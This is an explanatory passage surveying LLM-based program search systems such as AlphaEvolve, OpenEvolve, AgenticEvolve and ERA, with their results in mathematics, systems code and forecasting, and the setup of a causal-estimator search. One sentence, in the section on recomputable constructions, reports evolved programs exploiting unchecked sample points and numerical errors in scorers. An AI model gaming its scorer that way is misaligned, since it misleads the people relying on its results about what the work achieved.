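FunSearch asked a small model for one short function at a time and needed on the order of a million tries. In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a successor, AlphaEvolve, which spends much more on each candidate and needs far fewer of them. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
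|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | any |
| Time to score a candidate | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on specialized chips |
| Samples per search | millions | thousands |
| Models | small; larger ones brought no benefit | the strongest available; better ones help |
| Prompt | earlier programs only | also instructions, background material and results |
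| Scores | one | several at once |

### Longer programs and richer prompts

An AlphaEvolve user adds comments to a file to mark the blocks that may change, and the rest stays fixed, like FunSearch's skeleton. The user also writes the scorer, a function that runs the program and returns one or more numbers. Because the blocks can cover several functions, a single edit can make changes that only work together. In one example, the file trains an image classifier, and the model's edit makes the network deeper and switches to a training method that limits overfitting.

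FunSearch evolved functions that build a mathematical object from scratch. For many problems, AlphaEvolve instead evolved search procedures, each given a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. Early procedures tended to make large gains from a poor start, and later ones fine-tuned a nearly optimal object. Novikov and colleagues suspect that functions that build the object directly suit problems with highly symmetric solutions, and that search procedures suit other problems.

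The prompt contains several earlier programs with their scores, instructions for proposing changes, and anything the user adds, such as equations or research papers. It can also include a program's output. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes using this to speed up code that computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. The prompts included measurements from a profiler, a tool that records how a program uses memory and computing power, which gave the model clues about where the time went as well as the total. Deleting an unnecessary number conversion gave the largest single gain, nearly halving the running time.

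In the original AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues used the faster Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate most of the ideas and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate occasional better ones. Since July 2026, AlphaEvolve has been open to all Google Cloud customers, who provide a seed program and a scorer that runs on their own machines (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* lists Gemini 4 Argon as the default model for experiments created since October 26, 2026.

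Using several scores can help even when only one of them matters. AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. The programs in that search looked for multiplication schemes from many random starting points, and the scorer returned both the lowest number of multiplications and the share of starts that reached it. If two programs both get down to 49, one from a tenth of its starts and the other from half, the first score rates them equal, but the second favors the more reliable program, which is probably a better parent. Novikov and colleagues offer another explanation: programs that do well on different measures tend to be built differently, so a prompt that contains both kinds may elicit more varied ideas.

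### Testing in stages

AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing time on a single candidate, so the user can arrange tests in order of difficulty, and a program moves on only if it did well enough on the previous test. Suppose the full test takes an hour, a first test takes a minute, and one candidate in ten passes the first test. Scoring 100 candidates then takes less than 12 hours instead of 100. The drawback is that a program that would do well on the hard tests is dropped if it does poorly on the easy ones.

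Some first stages check only that a program works. Gorantala and colleagues rejected any candidate that gave wrong answers on random inputs or weakened the encryption, and rewarded speed only among the rest. In InferenceEvolve, Wang and colleagues first run a candidate on about a tenth of the training replicates and discard it if its score is below 0.001. Their score falls only with the logarithm of the error, so practically any program that returns usable estimates, good or bad, goes on to the full test. The first stage therefore saves time only on broken programs.

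### Keeping the best program of each kind

AlphaEvolve's archive combines islands with ideas from an algorithm called MAP-Elites. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, designed the algorithm to return many good solutions of different kinds instead of a single best one. The user chooses a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides each into ranges, which gives a grid of cells. The search then works as follows:

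1. Generate some random solutions, measure the features and performance of each, and put it in the matching cell.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make an altered copy of the solution in it.
3. Measure the copy's features and performance.
4. If the copy's cell is empty or its occupant performs worse, put the copy there. Otherwise discard the copy.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

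For programs, the features could be length and running time. Here is a small grid with invented scores, where higher is better:

| | Under 60 lines | 60–120 lines | Over 120 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 seconds | 0.41 | 0.52 | empty |
| 10 seconds or more | empty | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Suppose the search produces a slow 150-line program that scores 0.62. It would be the second-best program overall, but the search discards it because its cell already holds a program that scores 0.63. A fast 40-line program that scores 0.43 replaces the one in its cell, which scores 0.41. The search also keeps a fast 130-line program that scores only 0.30, because its cell is empty.

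A ranked list of the best four programs would instead add the program scoring 0.62, drop the one scoring 0.41, and reject the other two new programs. As the search went on, the list could fill up with near-copies of one long, slow program. The grid keeps weaker programs because their descendants sometimes overtake stronger programs, possibly in a different cell. Mouret and Clune found that the algorithm often beat standard methods even at finding the single best solution, but their paper is a preliminary draft and their experiments were on neural networks and soft robots, not code.

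The grid preserves only the kinds of variety that its features measure. A propensity-weighting estimator and an outcome regression with similar length and running time would fall in the same cell, and only the higher-scoring one would stay. FunSearch doesn't need a choice of features, because it clusters programs by their scores on the test inputs.

The open-source system OpenEvolve gives each island its own grid. It arranges the islands in a ring and occasionally copies good programs to neighboring islands. OpenEvolve favors strong programs when choosing parents, while Mouret and Clune's basic version picks them uniformly from the occupied cells. The prompt includes the parent, some of the best programs and a few chosen for being different.

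These mechanisms need a long search to have much effect. By default, OpenEvolve version 0.3.2 migrates programs after every 50 generations on an island. The causal runs had 100 iterations and four islands, so each island got about 25 new programs, too few to trigger migration at the default setting. With two features and ten ranges per feature, an island's grid has 100 cells, so 25 programs would leave at least three-quarters of them empty.

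### Diffs and full rewrites

A language model can change a program by writing only the changes, as a diff, or by rewriting the whole program. In AlphaEvolve's diffs, the model quotes the exact lines to replace and then gives the new ones, which the system substitutes. When the program is short or needs a complete overhaul, the user can have the model rewrite the whole block.

A diff shortens the model's output, and output tokens (the word fragments in which providers count text) often cost three to four times as much as input tokens. A two-line fix to a 500-line file takes a few lines as a diff but 500 as a full rewrite. The saving is small for short programs, especially with models that reason at length before answering. A 100-line program is roughly 1,000 tokens, while one reasoning model in OpenEvolve produced 15,000 to 27,000 output tokens per request, mostly reasoning.

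The system also can't apply a diff if its quoted lines don't match the file exactly, and the request is then wasted unless the system asks again. Rewrites avoid this problem, but the model has to reproduce code that already worked and may break it.

Diffs suit local improvements, such as a new clipping threshold for propensity scores, but switching to a different kind of estimator can change most of the program. Turning an outcome regression into a doubly robust estimator, for example, means adding a propensity model, a correction, and probably a new interval. Wang and colleagues therefore required full rewrites to encourage exploration of different families of causal methods. Estimators are short programs, so the rewrites added little output.

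### OpenEvolve and its successors

InferenceEvolve is built on OpenEvolve, which appeared within days of the AlphaEvolve paper. The launch post, *OpenEvolve* (2025), describes the same four parts as AlphaEvolve: a component that assembles prompts, a mix of language models, a pool of scorers, and a database of programs. One test was to place 26 circles in a unit square without overlap so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. The first program reached about 1.87. The final one reached 2.634, close to AlphaEvolve's 2.635, by calling a standard numerical optimizer. When progress stalled, the developers intervened by enlarging the population, adding an island and revising the instructions to suggest optimization techniques.

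According to OpenEvolve's documentation, an iteration costs 1 to 5 cents with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15 to 60 cents with OpenAI's o3. A thousand iterations with o3 would therefore cost $150 to $600, less than the estimate for a large FunSearch run, even though each program costs far more.

OpenEvolve also lets the scorer return error messages, warnings and other diagnostic output, which go into the next prompt. In Dria's company blog post *towards open evolutionary agents*, removing this feedback cut the evolved code's speed-up from 1.29 times to 1.07 times. Showing the model five top programs instead of three made almost no difference.

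Other systems try to get more from each model call or test. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) favors high-scoring parents with few offspring, rejects near-copies of existing programs before running them, and shifts its calls toward the models that have recently produced the largest improvements. It beat AlphaEvolve's circle-packing result after only 150 candidates.

*TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) extends OpenEvolve by asking for several different programs in one reply. This saves money when prompts are long, because the prompt is sent only once. If the prompt costs three cents and each program costs one cent to write, five separate calls cost 20 cents, while one call that returns five programs costs eight. TurboEvolve asks for more programs per call when an island stalls and fewer when every call brings an improvement.

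### Agents that run their own experiments

In all these systems, the model usually writes a candidate in one reply and can't run anything while writing, so it learns how a program behaves only from the scorer's results. An agent, meaning a language model that can use tools over many steps, could test its ideas first. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, October 2026) measures how much that helps.

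In AgenticEvolve, one agent runs each island and keeps a single conversation throughout the search. It edits a candidate program and can write and run its own test scripts, up to ten times before each submission. A submitted program goes to the scorer and then into a MAP-Elites grid. The agent gets back the score and a list of the island's best programs, occasionally including some from neighboring islands, and decides which ones to read and build on. For comparison, the team ran an otherwise identical version in which the agent couldn't run experiments.

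One task was online bin packing, with best fit as the seed program, as in FunSearch. The other was job-shop scheduling, where jobs arrive over time at a shop with ten machines and the program chooses which waiting operation a free machine does next. The agents had information on how the test cases were generated but no access to the cases. Each of three inexpensive models did five runs with each method. AgenticEvolve submitted 90 programs per run, and OpenEvolve had 180 iterations.

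Each cell in the table gives the result on the hidden cases that guided the search, then the result on unseen cases. Lower is better. Packing results are the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum, and the unseen cases are the OR1 dataset. Scheduling results are the average lateness relative to a published rule, which scores 1, and the unseen cases are new random job arrivals in the same five scenarios.

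| Task and model | AgenticEvolve | Same, without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing, DeepSeek | 3.42 / 2.92 | 5.54 / 5.12 | 5.74 / 5.12 |
| Packing, GLM | 4.46 / 4.14 | 6.30 / 5.61 | 5.54 / 4.95 |
| Packing, Qwen | 3.70 / 3.10 | 5.98 / 5.32 | 6.13 / 5.50 |
| Scheduling, DeepSeek | 0.840 / 0.846 | 0.970 / 0.974 | 0.911 / 0.923 |
| Scheduling, GLM | 0.847 / 0.863 | 0.928 / 0.952 | 0.931 / 0.944 |
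| Scheduling, Qwen | 0.820 / 0.841 | 0.981 / 0.978 | 0.978 / 0.999 |

AgenticEvolve had the best average in every row, on both hidden and unseen cases. FunSearch's rule scored 5.3% on OR1, about the same as the programs from OpenEvolve. Without experiments, the agents did no better than OpenEvolve overall, so the gain came from the experiments, not from the long conversation. With only five runs per group, two of the six differences from OpenEvolve on the hidden cases were not statistically significant.

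Early in one packing run, the agent generated 400 sequences of items and measured where best fit wasted space. Bins with less than 20 units left, too little for any item, accounted for 58% of the waste. The agent then estimated how much space a bin would eventually waste, given how much it had left, and wrote a rule that puts each item where it reduces this expected waste the most. It tuned the rule on its own sequences before submitting it. This first submission cut the excess on the hidden cases from 6.55% to 5.39%. FunSearch's rule also avoids leaving gaps too small to fill, but it was selected from many proposals made without such experiments.

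The average cost per run was $0.60 to $4.48 for AgenticEvolve and $0.48 to $3.06 for OpenEvolve. AgenticEvolve was cheaper with DeepSeek, which reasons at great length when it can't run code, and more expensive with the other two models. With GLM, the two systems produced programs of similar quality for the same money.

The agents could generate realistic test cases because the task description said how the real ones were made. Someone estimating a treatment effect from real data has no such description, so an agent's simulated datasets would be only as realistic as its assumptions. Peng and colleagues also didn't test stronger models, or how much the grid and the islands contribute once an agent chooses what to build on. Some other 2026 systems have dropped the outer search and let a single agent decide what to evaluate.

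## Kinds of tasks where program search has produced better code

The value of a higher score depends on what the scorer measures. For a mathematical construction, the score is a property of the finished object that anyone can recompute. For faster software, it is a measurement that depends on the machine and the workload. For a forecasting method, it is an average error on a sample of data, and some programs do well on a sample by luck. Estimators of treatment effects are most like forecasting methods.

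### Constructions that anyone can recompute

The standard method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices uses eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a scheme that uses seven. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's scheme at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a scheme that takes 48, the first improvement in 56 years for matrices of complex numbers. A scheme with 47 already existed, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve's scheme also works on blocks of larger matrices, where the reduction is greater. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, using it at five levels takes $48^5$ multiplications, about 10% fewer than the $49^5$ needed with Strassen's scheme.

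Novikov and colleagues started that search from a standard numerical method, which adjusts random numbers step by step until they form a working scheme. Fifteen successive changes turned it into the winning program. These included adding random noise and a penalty that pulls the numbers toward whole and half values. The scorer rounds every number to the nearest whole or half value, so a scheme that is only approximately right doesn't qualify. The team improved the best known count for 14 matrix sizes.

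These searches were part of a larger effort. Novikov and colleagues tried more than 50 open problems in mathematics, matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, extended the list to 67 problems and reported the failures as well. The mathematician Terence Tao is one of the four authors. A few of the improvements from both papers:

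| Problem | Better is | Best before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplications for two 4 × 4 complex matrices | fewer | 49 | 48 |
| Multiplications for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 6 matrix | fewer | 93 | 90 |
| Equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | more | 592 | 593 |
| Peak density of a sum | lower | 1.50992 | 1.5032 |
| Difference-base ratio | lower | 2.6571 | 2.6390 |

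In the peak-density problem, two numbers are drawn independently from the same distribution on an interval of length one half, and the aim is to choose the distribution that makes the peak density of their sum as low as possible. Mathematicians have proved that the peak can't be below 1.28, but a wide gap remains between that bound and the lowest peak found. The difference-base problem asks for a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to $n$. For example, the differences of {0, 1, 4, 6} include every number from 1 to 6, and the ratio of the set's squared size to $n$ is $4^2/6 \approx 2.67$.

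AlphaEvolve beat the difference-base record only after the researchers showed it code for a known family of sets. A hint also helped it search for the smallest Nikodym sets in a $q \times q$ grid over a finite field. In a Nikodym set, every point of the grid has a line through it whose other points all lie in the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve's sets left out only on the order of $q \log q$ points. Georgiev and colleagues reran the experiment and told the model that leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ points was possible. The programs soon reached that order of magnitude and eventually matched the known constructions. For $q = 10{,}201$, ignoring constant factors, $q^{3/2}$ is about a million and $q \log q$ is about 94,000.

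Programs that work for every problem size were harder to find than solutions for one size. The Kakeya needle problem is to overlap $n$ thin triangles, each pointing in a slightly different direction, so that they cover as little area as possible. For fixed values of $n$, AlphaEvolve beat a published construction by Keich within one or two hours. When the researchers asked for one readable program for all $n$, its first proposals did worse than Keich's for large $n$. It caught up only when the prompt suggested Keich's construction as a starting point.

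Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding the right combination of standard ideas, which people could have found with enough time, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. They report that results were always much better when an expert in the problem wrote the prompt, and that preparation took up to a few hours per problem on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, describes many months of effort to discover the constraints and scores that led to valid solutions. The two accounts are compatible if most of the 67 problems Georgiev and colleagues tried already had a clear quantity to optimize.

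An exact score prevents overfitting, since 593 spheres either fit or they don't, but other errors are still possible. Some scorers check a condition only at sample points or compute an integral numerically, and evolved programs have exploited the unchecked points and numerical errors. As with cap sets, a construction can raise only the lower bound, so the upper bound of 868 spheres in 11 dimensions still comes from proofs.

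### Running time, size and cost

When program search scores a new program by a measurement, someone has to check separately that the program still works correctly. The easiest way to ensure this is to let the search change only a decision that can't make the program incorrect.

Google's data centers assign each incoming job to a machine. An existing system finds the machines with enough room, and a short function ranks them. Novikov and colleagues evolved the ranking function, so even a bad candidate would only waste capacity. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processors that the job would use, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The evolved score is

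$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right).$$

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 GB. On a machine with 4 processors and 8 GB free, $c = m = 0.5$ and the score is −3. On a machine with 20 processors and 5 GB free, $c = 0.1$, $m = 0.8$ and the score is about −9. Choosing the second machine would leave 18 processors and 1 GB free, a combination few jobs could use. The team evolved the function in a simulator fed with past workloads, tested it on more recent ones, and then deployed it. Measurements across all of Google's data centers agreed with the simulator and showed that the function recovers 0.7% of their computing resources on average.

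The team also evolved the rule that splits a large matrix multiplication into blocks when Google trains its Gemini models. It kept half of the realistic input shapes out of the search to test whether the rule generalizes. The multiplications ran 23% faster on average than with the expert-designed rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

Encryption code carries more risk, because a fast program with a subtle error could give wrong answers or leak secrets. Gorantala and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for up to 24 hours on 100 of Google's chips, starting from libraries that experts had already optimized. The time for the main operation of one encryption scheme fell from 10 to 4 milliseconds. In another scheme, two operations became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. Passing tests on random inputs doesn't prove that the new code is equivalent to the original, and no tool can yet prove it automatically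 for such code, so a programmer reviews the winning version before it goes into the library.

Compilers, which translate source code into machine code, have been a demanding test because engineers have tuned them for decades. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to evolve the inlining rule in LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit. Inlining copies a function's body into the place that calls it, which saves the time taken by the call but can make the program longer. LLVM checks separately whether each inlining is legal, so any rule gives a correct program.

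The first goal was to make programs smaller, and the scorer measured the size of one of Google's search applications. In a day and a half, the search found a rule that made the application 5.23% smaller than LLVM's own rule did. The evolved code has 143 lines, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's. Chen and colleagues then tested their best rule on later versions of the application from four consecutive months, and the savings stayed between 5.75% and 5.95%. On more than ten other Google programs, the average saving was 8.79%, compared with 8.52% from a neural network that Google had trained for the same decision. These results indicate that the rule was not merely fitted to the first application.

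*Let the Barbarians In* by Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) covers a wider range of computer systems research, with ten published problems that include scheduling and load balancing. The Berkeley team ran three open systems on each problem: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, and GEPA, which has the model write an assessment of how a program performed. Each run had 100 iterations, took one to eight hours, and cost at most $30. One evolved program spread the parts of a large language model across graphics processors as evenly as a company's in-house program did, and computed the assignment 13 times as fast.

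The team repeated every run three times, which shows how much a single result can mislead. The table gives averages and spreads for four of the problems, with GPT-5 as the model:

| Problem | Published method | OpenEvolve | GEPA | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying data between clouds (cost, lower is better) | 626 | 927 ± 171 | 690 ± 74 | 955 ± 125 |
| Jobs with deadlines on cheap, interruptible machines (lower is better) | 101.7 | 112.7 ± 4.2 | 99.1 ± 1.5 | 107.2 ± 1.7 |
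| The same across several regions (lower is better) | 92.3 | 81.5 ± 0.1 | 79.5 ± 1.5 | 79.8 ± 0.7 |
| Ordering database transactions (higher is better) | 2,725 | 4,239 ± 90 | 3,752 ± 204 | 4,090 ± 338 |

All three systems clearly beat the published method in the last two rows. On the single-region deadline problem, only GEPA beat it on average, and on copying data none did, even when Cheng and colleagues switched to Gemini 3. The spread on that problem is larger than many of the differences between systems.

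Cheng and colleagues argue that performance problems suit program search because researchers can measure speed directly, can easily check that a scheduler still runs every job, and usually need to change only a little code. However, most of their tests ran in simulators, which can be wrong about the real system, and they warn that solutions are "only as strong as their evaluators".

### Scores computed from data

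Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which writes scientific software that has to predict well or process data well, is the system most similar to a search for causal estimators. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes ERA and tests it in six scientific areas.

ERA gives a language model a description of the task, the way of scoring, and one earlier program with its results. The model rewrites the program, a sandbox runs it, and the new version joins a tree as a child of the old one. There are no islands and no grid, and no program ever leaves the tree. To pick the next program to rewrite, ERA computes for each program $u$

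$$\text{rank}(u) + c \cdot \frac{1}{|T|} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + V(u)}$$

and takes the highest value. The rank grows with the program's score, $|T|$ is the number of programs in the tree, $V(u)$ is one plus the number of the program's descendants, $N$ is the sum of all the $V$ values, and $c$ is a constant, which the team set to 1. The second term is a bonus for programs that the search has rarely built on.

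In a tree of 100 programs with $N = 400$, the bonus is 0.2 divided by $1 + V(u)$, and the ranks are scaled so that the best program gets 1. If that program has eight descendants, its total is 1 + 0.2/10 = 1.02. A program with rank 0.93 and no descendants gets 0.93 + 0.2/2 = 1.03, so ERA rewrites the second program next. This lets the search return to an old branch when the current one stops improving. Aygün and colleagues developed the design on 16 beginner-level prediction contests from the website Kaggle.

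ERA can also follow ideas from the scientific literature. One task was batch integration, which means removing technical differences between single-cell measurements of gene activity from different laboratories or experiments while keeping the biological differences. A public leaderboard scores methods for this task with 13 measures on six datasets, and ERA beat every method on it even without advice. In each of nine further searches, the prompt included a model-written summary of the paper behind a published method. Eight of the nine resulting programs beat the original method.

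ERA's best program scored 14% higher than the best published method, partly because it combined two methods. It first corrected the data with ComBat, an older and simpler method, and then matched similar cells across batches, using the method described in the prompt. When the researchers added the ComBat step to the published matching method by hand, that method improved too.

Aygün and colleagues then deliberately combined 11 programs in pairs. For each of the 55 pairs, they asked a model to explain how the two programs differed, then ran a new search with instructions to merge the best of both. In 24 cases, the result beat both of the programs it came from. Other AI tools proposed 21 more ideas. Altogether, 40 of the 87 methods beat every method on the leaderboard.

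The second large task was forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions in American states up to three weeks ahead. Dozens of expert teams submit weekly forecasts to a hub coordinated by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The hub combines them into an ensemble, which has usually been hard to beat. The score penalizes inaccurate forecasts and badly calibrated uncertainty, so lower is better. Over the 2024–25 season, ERA's programs averaged 26 and the ensemble 29. In a separate test over three weeks, 14 of ERA's forecasting strategies beat the ensemble, and ten of those combined two earlier strategies.

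All these results would mean little if the search had scored its programs on the test data, because the best of several hundred programs is partly the luckiest. The team separated the two as follows:

| Task | Data that guided the search | Data for the final comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Batch integration | 20,000 cells from a dataset outside the leaderboard | all six leaderboard datasets, 1.7 million cells |
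| COVID-19 forecasts over the season | the six weeks before each forecasting period | the forecasting period itself |
| General forecasting benchmark (GIFT-Eval) | the benchmark's validation data | the benchmark's official test data |

For batch integration, the team ran several searches for the same method and used another 20,000 cells to choose among them. It also left out a published method that uses the cells' known types, because the leaderboard's measures depend on those types.

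ERA's batch integration result is the most convincing, because nearly half of the methods beat the leaderboard on data from other studies. The COVID-19 comparison is weaker because the expert teams forecast in real time, whereas ERA used the data as they stood on May 1, 2025. Health agencies often correct such figures after the first report, so ERA may have had more accurate numbers than the experts. The separate test of the 14 strategies covered only three forecast dates.

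On GIFT-Eval, which contains 97 datasets from seven fields, ERA wrote a separate program for each of 92 datasets and beat every entry on the May 2025 leaderboard. Finding a single program for all the datasets took more human guidance. The first search reached an error of 0.82, where 1 is the error of repeating the last season's values. A second search reached 0.77 after the researchers allowed more preset configurations and suggested a library of public holidays, and a final round of refinement lowered the error to 0.734. The benchmark's organizers later changed its rules and scoring, so the ranking holds only for that date.

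Aygün and colleagues also compared ERA's tree search of 128 programs with the best of 1,000 independent attempts, using two tasks and five language models. ERA scored better in nine of the ten comparisons. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the error on influenza forecasts was 72.7 for the tree search and 92.4 for the best independent attempt. Three of the ten differences, including the one where ERA scored worse, were no larger than the usual variation between runs, and the scores come from validation data, not from the final test sets.

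ERA's separation of search and test data works because the actual number of hospital admissions is known three weeks later. A search for estimators can use ERA's loop, but it can't repeat ERA's final test on real data, because the true effects are never observed.

### What the successes have in common

Quick automatic scoring and a score that reflects partial improvements are among the conditions that Romera-Paredes and colleagues named for FunSearch, and these tasks largely meet both. When a test is slow, the loop has to be designed to compensate. In the compiler work, every new rule required rebuilding the compiler, so Chen and colleagues had the model write rules with adjustable constants, and a separate optimizer tried many values without another rebuild. The share of candidates that failed to run fell from over 65% to 13%, and it took about five hours to reduce size by more than 5%.

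Sometimes people have to design the score to give partial credit. When AlphaEvolve searched for a way to fit 593 spheres around a central one, its scorer placed all 593 and added up how far each pair overlapped, instead of counting how many fit. A slightly better arrangement therefore got a slightly better score, and zero meant success. Georgiev and colleagues similarly report that, for a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, scoring by the distances between them worked better and faster than counting the touching pairs would have.

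A good starting program helps most where experts have already done well. Chen and colleagues also evolved inlining rules for speed instead of size, starting from a rule that never inlines anything. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search got stuck 2.4% behind LLVM. With the stronger Gemini 3 Pro and the same start, it still hadn't beaten LLVM after 100 iterations and about a week. When Gemini 3 Pro started instead from the best rule in the Gemini 2.5 Pro run, the search ended 0.61% ahead of LLVM. That gain is small and was measured on the benchmark that guided the search. A strong start isn't always necessary, since AlphaEvolve's mathematical searches began from simple or random constructions, and ERA beat the batch integration leaderboard without any published method in its prompt. In several of the hard cases, a hint in the prompt served the same purpose as a strong starting program.

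### Program search and the large results of 2026

The largest mathematical results of 2026 came from a different method. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company solved that problem in September by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. Groups of agents worked on different versions of the question. The successful group had about 10,000 agents, which exchanged messages, read a stored copy of the web, ran code and wrote a proof. This took 88 hours, and writing the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17.

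The account describes no archive of scored programs. In the step closest to evolution, OpenAI had another AI tool collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others, much as islands exchange programs. These insights were unfinished, unscored mathematics. The papers with the proofs don't describe the method, as *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) points out, so OpenAI's announcement is the main source on it.

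Anthropic's August result on the Riemann hypothesis also came from a team of agents. It proved that more than 66% of the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on the critical line, as the hypothesis predicts. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that one model generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about 60 subordinate agents. The mathematician Levent Alpöge has since announced a proof of the full hypothesis, which he found while working with Claude and released in Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says the proof is reportedly about 17 million lines long.

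Half-finished proofs remain hard to score, as the FunSearch team noted. Program search is still very cheap where a graded score exists. Georgiev and colleagues beat the published record for the peak-density problem with a few dollars' worth of calls to a small model, whereas OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens of output to reach the Navier–Stokes proof.

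## Setting up the search for causal estimators

A search for causal estimators can give each candidate a graded score, which a half-finished proof lacks, if the data come from a simulation with known true effects. InferenceEvolve runs such a search with OpenEvolve. It takes a description of the data, a seed program and a set of simulated datasets, and returns a Python function that estimates treatment effects from data in the same format. Wang and colleagues released the work in April 2026. The machine learning conference ICML lists a revised version under the title *Towards Automated Causal Effect Estimation with Self-Evolving AI*.

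### Earlier searches

Researchers had already automated the design of estimators without a language model. *NESTER* (Reddy and Balasubramanian, 2024) defines a small programming language whose parts come from published neural-network methods for estimating effects. The parts include a small network, a network that several branches share, an if-then-else rule and a propensity model. One combination works much like TARNet, a well-known design in which a shared network processes a person's characteristics and two branches then predict the outcome, one with treatment and one without.

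NESTER builds a program step by step, starting from a blank and replacing each blank with a part that may contain further blanks. At each step it continues with the unfinished program that has the lowest expected penalty, which is the penalty for the parts so far plus a deliberately low guess at the remaining penalty. The aim is a program with few parts and a small squared error in predicting outcomes.

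Because that error depends only on recorded outcomes, NESTER can run on real data without knowing any true effects. But a program can predict outcomes well and effects badly, like the T-learner in Kennedy's jagged-curve example. NESTER also can't use ideas its designers left out of the language.

*LLM-enhanced Score Function Evolution for Causal Structure Learning* (2025) introduced L-SFE, which is closer to FunSearch but addresses a different causal problem. It looks for the causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others, rather than the size of an effect. A common method is to score how well each candidate graph fits the data and search for the best one. The standard scoring rules are reliable with unlimited data but can favor the wrong graph in small samples. L-SFE uses a language model to write new scoring rules as code. To test a rule, it simulates data from random graphs,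 uses a simple search to find the best graph under that rule, and measures how far the result is from the true graph.

*CausalEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses causal reasoning to steer a program search, rather than searching for causal estimators. It treats a program's features, such as its optimization technique, as treatments and the program's score as the outcome. The system estimates roughly how much each feature raises the score, and the language model uses those estimates when proposing new programs. The team accepts that the estimates may be biased because it only needs to rank the features correctly.

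### The four benchmarks

InferenceEvolve runs a separate search on each of four benchmarks.

IHDP comes from the Infant Health and Development Program, a randomized experiment with premature infants of low birth weight. Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, explain how Jennifer Hill turned it into a test of confounding in 2011. Hill removed the treated infants with nonwhite mothers, which left 139 treated and 608 untreated infants with 25 recorded characteristics each. The characteristics and treatments are real, but the outcomes are simulated. In the most widely used version, the expected outcomes without and with treatment are

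$$\mu_0(x) = \exp\bigl((x + A)\beta\bigr), \qquad \mu_1(x) = x\beta - \omega.$$

The coefficients $\beta$ are random, and most are zero. The offset $A$ is fixed, and $\omega$ is chosen in each replicate so that the average effect on the treated is exactly 4. The untreated outcome grows exponentially with $x\beta$, while the treated outcome grows linearly. If we ignore the offset, an infant with $x\beta = 3$ has an expected untreated outcome of 20.1, compared with 2.7 for an infant with $x\beta = 1$. Their expected treated outcomes differ by only 2, so the effects on these two infants differ by about 15. How much effects vary between infants depends on the coefficients, so some replicates are much harder than others.

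ACIC 2016 comes from the data challenge of the American (formerly Atlantic) Causal Inference Conference. Dorie, Hill and colleagues (2017) describe what the field learned from it in *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference*. The organizers kept 58 real characteristics of 4,802 people from the Collaborative Perinatal Project, an American study of pregnancies and child development, and simulated both the treatments and the outcomes. According to Curth and van der Schaar, the organizers created 77 settings that differ in the shape of the outcome formulas, the strength of confounding, the overlap between groups and how much the effect varies. InferenceEvolve uses five simulated processes with 40 datasets each.

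The LaLonde benchmark builds on the job-training data that LaLonde used in 1986. The prompt describes the data as participants in the training program plus a comparison group from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey of American households. Each person has eight recorded characteristics, including earnings in 1974 and 1975, and the outcome is earnings in 1978. Since the benchmark measures √PEHE, its outcomes must be simulated. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) describes one published generator, RealCause, which fits models to the real data and draws new treatments and outcomes from those models. Wang and colleagues do not name the generator they used.

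One of their results fits poorly with the prompt's warning of "strong selection bias between groups". Of the ordinary methods they tested on LaLonde, the raw difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people estimated the average effect best. That method works in a randomized experiment but should do badly under strong selection bias, so the simulated data may be less confounded than the prompt suggests.

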